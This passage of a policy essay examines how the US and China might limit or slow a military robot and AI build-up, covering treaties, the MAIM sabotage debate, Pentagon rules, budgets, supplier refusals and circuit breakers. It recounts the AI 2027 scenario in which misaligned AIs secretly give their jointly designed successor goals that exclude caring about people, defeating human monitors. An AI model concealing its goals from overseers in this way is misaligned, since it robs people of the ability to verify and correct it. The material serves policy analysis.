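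Better information could still make bargaining easier, and Plan A's audits would make a secret data centre much harder to run. On dividing the gains, Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, observes that rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves. For example, China could supply magnets each month in return for American chips. Either government could stop deliveries as soon as it found a violation, without threatening war. Stockpiles would weaken the arrangement, so inspectors would have to count them too.

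### An AI bound by a treaty

*AI 2027* describes a more radical way to make both governments keep an agreement. If people learned to align superintelligent AI reliably, the two countries could design one together that was aligned to a treaty instead of to one country's wishes. They would then replace their existing systems with it.

*AI 2027* explains why neither side would dare to cheat partway through the replacement. If one government breaks the deal when the new AI has taken over 30% of each country's systems, that government has to fight both its opponent and the 30% of its own infrastructure that now obeys the treaty. Once the replacement is nearly complete, hidden data centres become dangerous to the country that owns them, because its own AI will look for them and report them. This would largely solve the commitment problem, because the machines would refuse to carry out a future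 leader's decision to break the treaty.

The protection would be weakest at the start. When only 5% of the systems had been replaced, a government that broke the deal would face little resistance at home. Each side would also have to verify that the other was replacing its systems, so ordinary inspections would still be necessary at first. The two governments would also lose the ability to correct mistakes in the treaty, unless it included an amendment process that both could trust.

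In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the plan fails because the two countries' misaligned AIs propose and design the joint successor, Consensus-1. International monitors watch the United States replace the chips that run its old AI. The replacement is real, but the new system inherits its goals from both of its designers, and those goals don't include caring about people. The monitors could verify which chips were installed but not the goals of the AI running on them.

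So alignment would have to be solved before the two governments could rely on a treaty-bound AI, and people would need a way to check its goals without relying on the AIs that built it. If the two governments began ordering robots before alignment was solved, they would need a cruder agreement that people could enforce themselves.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The main international talks on autonomous weapons are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) reports that the convention's expert group agreed by consensus on 4 September 2026 on elements for a possible set of rules, but left open whether those rules would be binding. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty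 Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners asked the convention's November 2026 review conference to allow one year to negotiate a binding protocol.

In October, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations. The conference, which ended early on 21 November, instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity.

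The convention works by consensus, so a few countries can block what most of the others want. More than 100 states supported binding rules. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reports that Russia dragged out the talks and that the United States also did not support such rules.

Even a binding protocol might do little to prevent a robot build-up. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (A News, 2026) explains that the talks concern only autonomous weapons, and that not all military drones are autonomous. A country could comply and still order any number of robots that aren't autonomous weapons. A protocol could still help if it required real human control over each attack, because a country would then need many more operators, and two robot forces would be less likely to start a war by accident.

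The United States and China have their own talks, which began with a much narrower issue. In 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but little cooperation followed. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start government talks on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

The two governments announced the few details after Xi's visit to Washington in September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The two sides said they would exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said the next exchange would be by November, and Beijing said it would be in November. As of early December, no result of that exchange seems to be public,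 so the September statements are the best guide to what the two governments have accepted. Those statements contain no limit on robots, factories or AI.

The incident channel was unfinished when the two governments announced it. The Greek news site InfoCom noted that the White House had not said when it would start, which incidents it would cover or what information the two sides would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggested that an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. Both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report such incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

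A working communication channel between the two militaries could still be useful well before any agreement on robot numbers. If a Chinese patrol robot rammed an American one near Taiwan, officers who could reach each other quickly might establish that neither government had ordered the collision. They would have to believe each other, and regular calls about smaller incidents would give them some basis for judging whether to.

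## What could slow a build-up without a treaty?

If the United States and China never agree on limits, four things could still slow a robot build-up: a rival's threat of sabotage, law and budgets at home, suppliers who refuse to take part, and rules built into the robots and their chain of command. Even a restraint that only delays the build-up can be useful. By the earlier arithmetic on head starts, a six-month delay would leave a country with 29% fewer robots if its robot count doubles every 12 months, and 75% fewer if it doubles every three months. But a restraint that takes years to work, or that leaders drop as soon as they are frightened, would achieve little.

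### The threat of sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, described how great powers might deter each other from racing to superintelligence. They called this deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A country that alone had superintelligence might invent weapons that overcame its rivals' nuclear forces, so the rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. A government that expected this would have less reason to race.

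Under MAIM, a state threatens to disable a rival's dangerous AI project before it succeeds, whereas under mutual assured destruction, which the name echoes, a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) recommend an escalation ladder, so that a government could show its alarm with limited sabotage before considering anything more severe. They most want to deter AI research that AIs carry out without people, because it could turn a small lead into a huge one.

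Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* estimates how likely Chinese sabotage is to work, assuming the United States leads in AI. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. In that case, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the first two gives a 42% chance of the delay. Including the third gives about a 25% chance that the United States also gives up the race. All three inputs are one researcher's judgement.

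Critics doubt that a government would know when to act. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague line can deter too. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not defined "sufficiently", but rivals still seem reluctant to test the threshold.

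The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours stopping advanced AI much earlier, thinks the proposed line comes too late. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that a rival might have almost no time to respond once AIs can do all the research, and that developers could approach that point in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the remaining time at months to years.

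MIRI also finds the plan circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but a government can't threaten to respond to something it can't see. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that reliable observation is harder than the plan's proponents admit. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM.

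Another objection is that sabotage would only slow a rival down. According to MIRI, Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected just 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both continued at a slower pace. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to prevent superintelligence, but a delay is still useful when the aim is only to slow a robot build-up.

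### Could the threat cover robot factories?

Hendrycks and Khoja's argument is about data centres, and only part of it applies to factories. Like data centres, factories are large, hard to hide and dependent on supply chains that a powerful state could interrupt. But Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could hit even the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons, and a robot industry might have thousands of plants and suppliers.

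The line would also be harder to draw, because robot factories nearly always have a commercial use, whereas a fleet of AIs doing research without people is at least unusual. A strike on factories that also made delivery vans and farm machines would look like an ordinary attack on a country's economy.

Growth would further weaken the threat of sabotage. To keep a rival's robots and factories from increasing, a saboteur would have to destroy about 6% of them every month if they doubled every 12 months, or about 21% if they doubled every three. A covert campaign could hardly destroy that much in either case, and the surviving robots would be repairing the damage.

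Sabotage would slow a build-up most if it came before AGI, because delaying the AI would also delay everything it was going to build. After AGI, a country that lost half its data centres could keep its factories running by giving the remaining chips to the AIs that managed them. Trade restrictions would be less violent. China could stop selling magnets to the United States, and the United States could tighten its limits on selling chips to China. These restrictions would take effect as stockpiles ran out, which might be too late if the other side had prepared.

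Fear of a rival makes this restraint stronger, because a frightened government is more willing to carry out its threat, but it also makes the restraint more dangerous. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other's progress so intensely that it misreads what it sees. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that an AI race will make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. Delaney writes that attacks on AI infrastructure inside the United States would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

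The two camps disagree most sharply about protecting AI projects from attack. Mazarr wants the United States to promise formally not to attack China's projects, and to hide, disperse and defend its own, so that neither side could gain by striking first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for a more resilient AI industry, drawing on the measures that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Hendrycks and Khoja would see a rival's hardening of its projects as a sign of belligerence if it also refused to negotiate or allow inspections. A buried data centre could make its owner feel safe enough to wait while convincing the other government that it had to act soon.

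Mazarr's case depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive in many small, uneven steps, with no single moment at which one side wins. That description seems reasonable for factories that double in a year, but it would fit much less well if they doubled every three months.

Protecting factories could also slow a robot build-up. A government that expected its factories to survive an attack could put off ordering weapons, because it could still make them after a war began.

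### Laws and budgets

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Scharre led the team that wrote the original in 2012, and the department reissued it in January 2023. The 2023 text doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Scharre told Rodriguez that American officers strongly believe people should stay "in the loop", but that this is not official policy.

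The directive works mainly through reviews. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces use them. Developers must test each weapon under realistic conditions and show that it will complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, that it will stop or ask for instructions.

| | What it forbids | What leaders can waive |
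|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 text | Developing or fielding most autonomous weapons without senior review | The deputy defense secretary can waive the review for urgent military need, but not the legal review |
| Congress's control of funds | Spending money that Congress has not provided | The Pentagon can move limited sums between accounts |
| China | No known public counterpart to the directive | The Communist Party's leaders decide |

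The senior review also has standing exceptions, including one for operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks. An administration can rewrite the directive itself, because it is department policy and not a statute. Since December 2023 the law has required the defense secretary to tell Congress about changes, but the notice can come up to 30 days after they are made.

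The directive doesn't limit how many weapons can be built. The officials review a weapon but not the size of the order, so a government could get one design approved and build a million copies. The directive doesn't cover unarmed robots.

Congress can limit how many robots the US military buys, because it decides how much the Pentagon may spend. The Constitution forbids taking money from the Treasury without an appropriation, and it forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time. The Antideficiency Act sets penalties for officials who commit money that Congress hasn't appropriated.

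The Pentagon can redirect some of its budget. The main transfer provision for 2024 let it move up to $6 billion to unforeseen needs of higher priority, but not to anything Congress had refused to fund. Six billion dollars would buy two million small drones at $3,000 each, or 60,000 humanoid robots at $100,000 each.

A determined president can find more money than Congress approves. In 2019, after Congress had declined to pay for most of a border wall, President Trump declared a national emergency and redirected $3.6 billion from military construction to the wall. Both houses voted to end the emergency, but he vetoed their resolution, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house.

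Congress might not try to limit spending in a real scare. Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it approved $40 billion in emergency spending with no votes against. The dispute over drone money in 2026 went on for months because few legislators felt that kind of urgency. Budget disputes could therefore delay a build-up for a year or more while leaders were only worried about China, but a shock could end that delay within a week.

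China's government has told the UN talks on autonomous weapons that some of these weapons are unacceptable, but its 2022 paper defined the unacceptable ones very narrowly. A weapon would have to be lethal, act without human control for its whole mission, be impossible to stop once launched, kill indiscriminately and learn to do more than people expected, so a robot with a working off switch would not qualify.

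China has no independent legislature that could withhold the money. The National People's Congress approves the budget but has never rejected one, and the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, commands the armed forces. The Party's own concern about control could more plausibly slow a build-up. Chinese units have political officers who share authority with their commanders. The Party takes such care over its soldiers' loyalty that it might hesitate to give weapons to software it doesn't fully understand, though it might also decide that robots would be more loyal than soldiers.

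### When suppliers refuse

A company could slow a build-up by refusing a military order, which it can do in a day. Anthropic was supplying its Claude models to the Pentagon, including for classified work, on terms that excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026, Hegseth directed that the department's AI contracts allow any lawful use. Anthropic refused to drop the two exclusions.

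In a statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that current AI was not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, though such weapons might prove critical to national defence. He said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer to work on making them more reliable, and that officials had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to remove the exclusions. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either of the excluded uses, but would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions.

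The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that could also lose it business with military contractors, and allowed up to six months for the changeover. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. OpenAI accepted all lawful uses, but said its models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or policy required human control. It also said the contract referred to the rules in force at the time, including Directive 3000.09, so that later changes would not loosen it.

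Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the government's measures as probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different law while it considered the case. Both rulings were preliminary, and neither required the Pentagon to keep buying from Anthropic.

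An American company could therefore refuse publicly and sue the government, but it could not stop a competitor from taking the work. Hegseth's six-month deadline roughly indicates how long the Pentagon thought it might need to replace a system already in use. That may be about the longest delay one supplier could cause, and only if it cut off service immediately. Anthropic had instead offered to help with a smooth transition.

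A refusal would matter more if every capable company refused, but that is hard to achieve. If four companies could supply the AI for a robot army, and each independently had a 50% chance of refusing, the chance that all four would refuse would be only 1 in 16.

Rivalry also weakens such promises. In 2018, after about 4,000 employees protested, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage and promised not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025, when two senior executives cited global competition for leadership in AI.

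In 2022 six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics and China's Unitree, made a similar pledge, saying they would not put weapons on their general-purpose robots or help customers do so. Such a pledge slows an army that needs the maker's help with the design much more than one that can buy ordinary robots and fit the weapons itself. After AGI, an army's own AI might do that engineering, and a government that already held copies of a company's AI models might not need the company's cooperation.

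### Calls to slow AI itself

AI companies could also slow a build-up by delaying AGI. In June 2026, according to Ferguson, Anthropic said it was concerned that its models might be approaching unmanageable self-improvement, and called for a pause. In September one of its researchers, Jacob Coxon, resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone. That month Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier and promised to match that commitment.

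The White House did not adopt a slower pace as policy. Axios reported that Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press reported that he also vowed never to "stifle" AI.

Ferguson thinks proposals for a pause are unwise and unlikely to succeed. He argues that everyone would have to comply and that developers can easily conceal or falsify software and training data. A company can slow down on its own, but if its closest competitor is three months behind, it can delay AGI by only about three months. A joint slowdown by the leading American companies could last longer. It would also give the US government a reason to intervene if Chinese companies kept going.

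### Rules for design and command

Armed forces can build restraints into their robots and command procedures, and legislatures can require them to. If these rules are set before mass production starts, they take effect as soon as a robot enters service. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) argue in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper mainly about civilian robots, that governments should start building the necessary institutions now, because it will probably be too late once the technology has arrived.

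A rule that a human must authorise each use of force would keep a person responsible for every decision, and it could also limit the size of a robot army. If every armed robot needed its own operator, and it took four people to staff each operator's post around the clock, a million robots would need 4 million operators, about three times the number of Americans on active duty. If one operator could supervise 100 robots, 40,000 operators would be enough. The rule would therefore slow a build-up only if it also limited how many robots one person could supervise.

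Divided command is meant to stop any one person from using the whole force. Similarly, no member of an American nuclear crew can carry out a launch alone. A robot army could have several commands, each with authority over only its own machines, and any order to deploy robots at home could need a second approval from outside the armed forces. Divided command mainly protects against the kind of coup described earlier, but it might also slow a build-up slightly, because more people would have to agree to each expansion.

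An independent shutdown lets people who don't command the robots stop them, using equipment that the robots' own AI doesn't run. In one version, a robot returns to base unless a person renews its orders, so that a force nobody is supervising would stand down by default.

Scharre considers a total ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic but thinks "circuit breakers" are vital. He takes the term from stock markets. In the United States, for most of the trading day, a 7% fall in the main share index halts trading for 15 minutes. A military equivalent could make machines pause after a set time, after a set number of shots or outside a set area, until a person told them to continue. Directive 3000.09 already sets limits on time and area for individual weapons.

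Scharre compares the commanders of a future robot force to coaches on the sidelines, who can change the general instructions but can't direct every move. Circuit breakers would give commanders regular chances to step in. The breakers could make a large force less likely to start a war by accident, and so less alarming to the other side, but they would not reduce the number of robots a country built.

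Whether such rules survive fear of a rival depends on how much they hamper armed forces in battle. Scharre expects armed forces to keep whatever works there, which puts pressure on any rule that slows a robot's response. Rules that protect a country's own robots from its enemies are more likely to last. Vermeer and colleagues worry that an adversary could take over millions of civilian robots in the United States, particularly if Chinese companies had supplied them, and they recommend mandatory security standards. Fear of China would give a government more reason to want those standards. The standards would also slow a government that wanted to seize the robots for its own army, unless it had kept a way to get past the protections.
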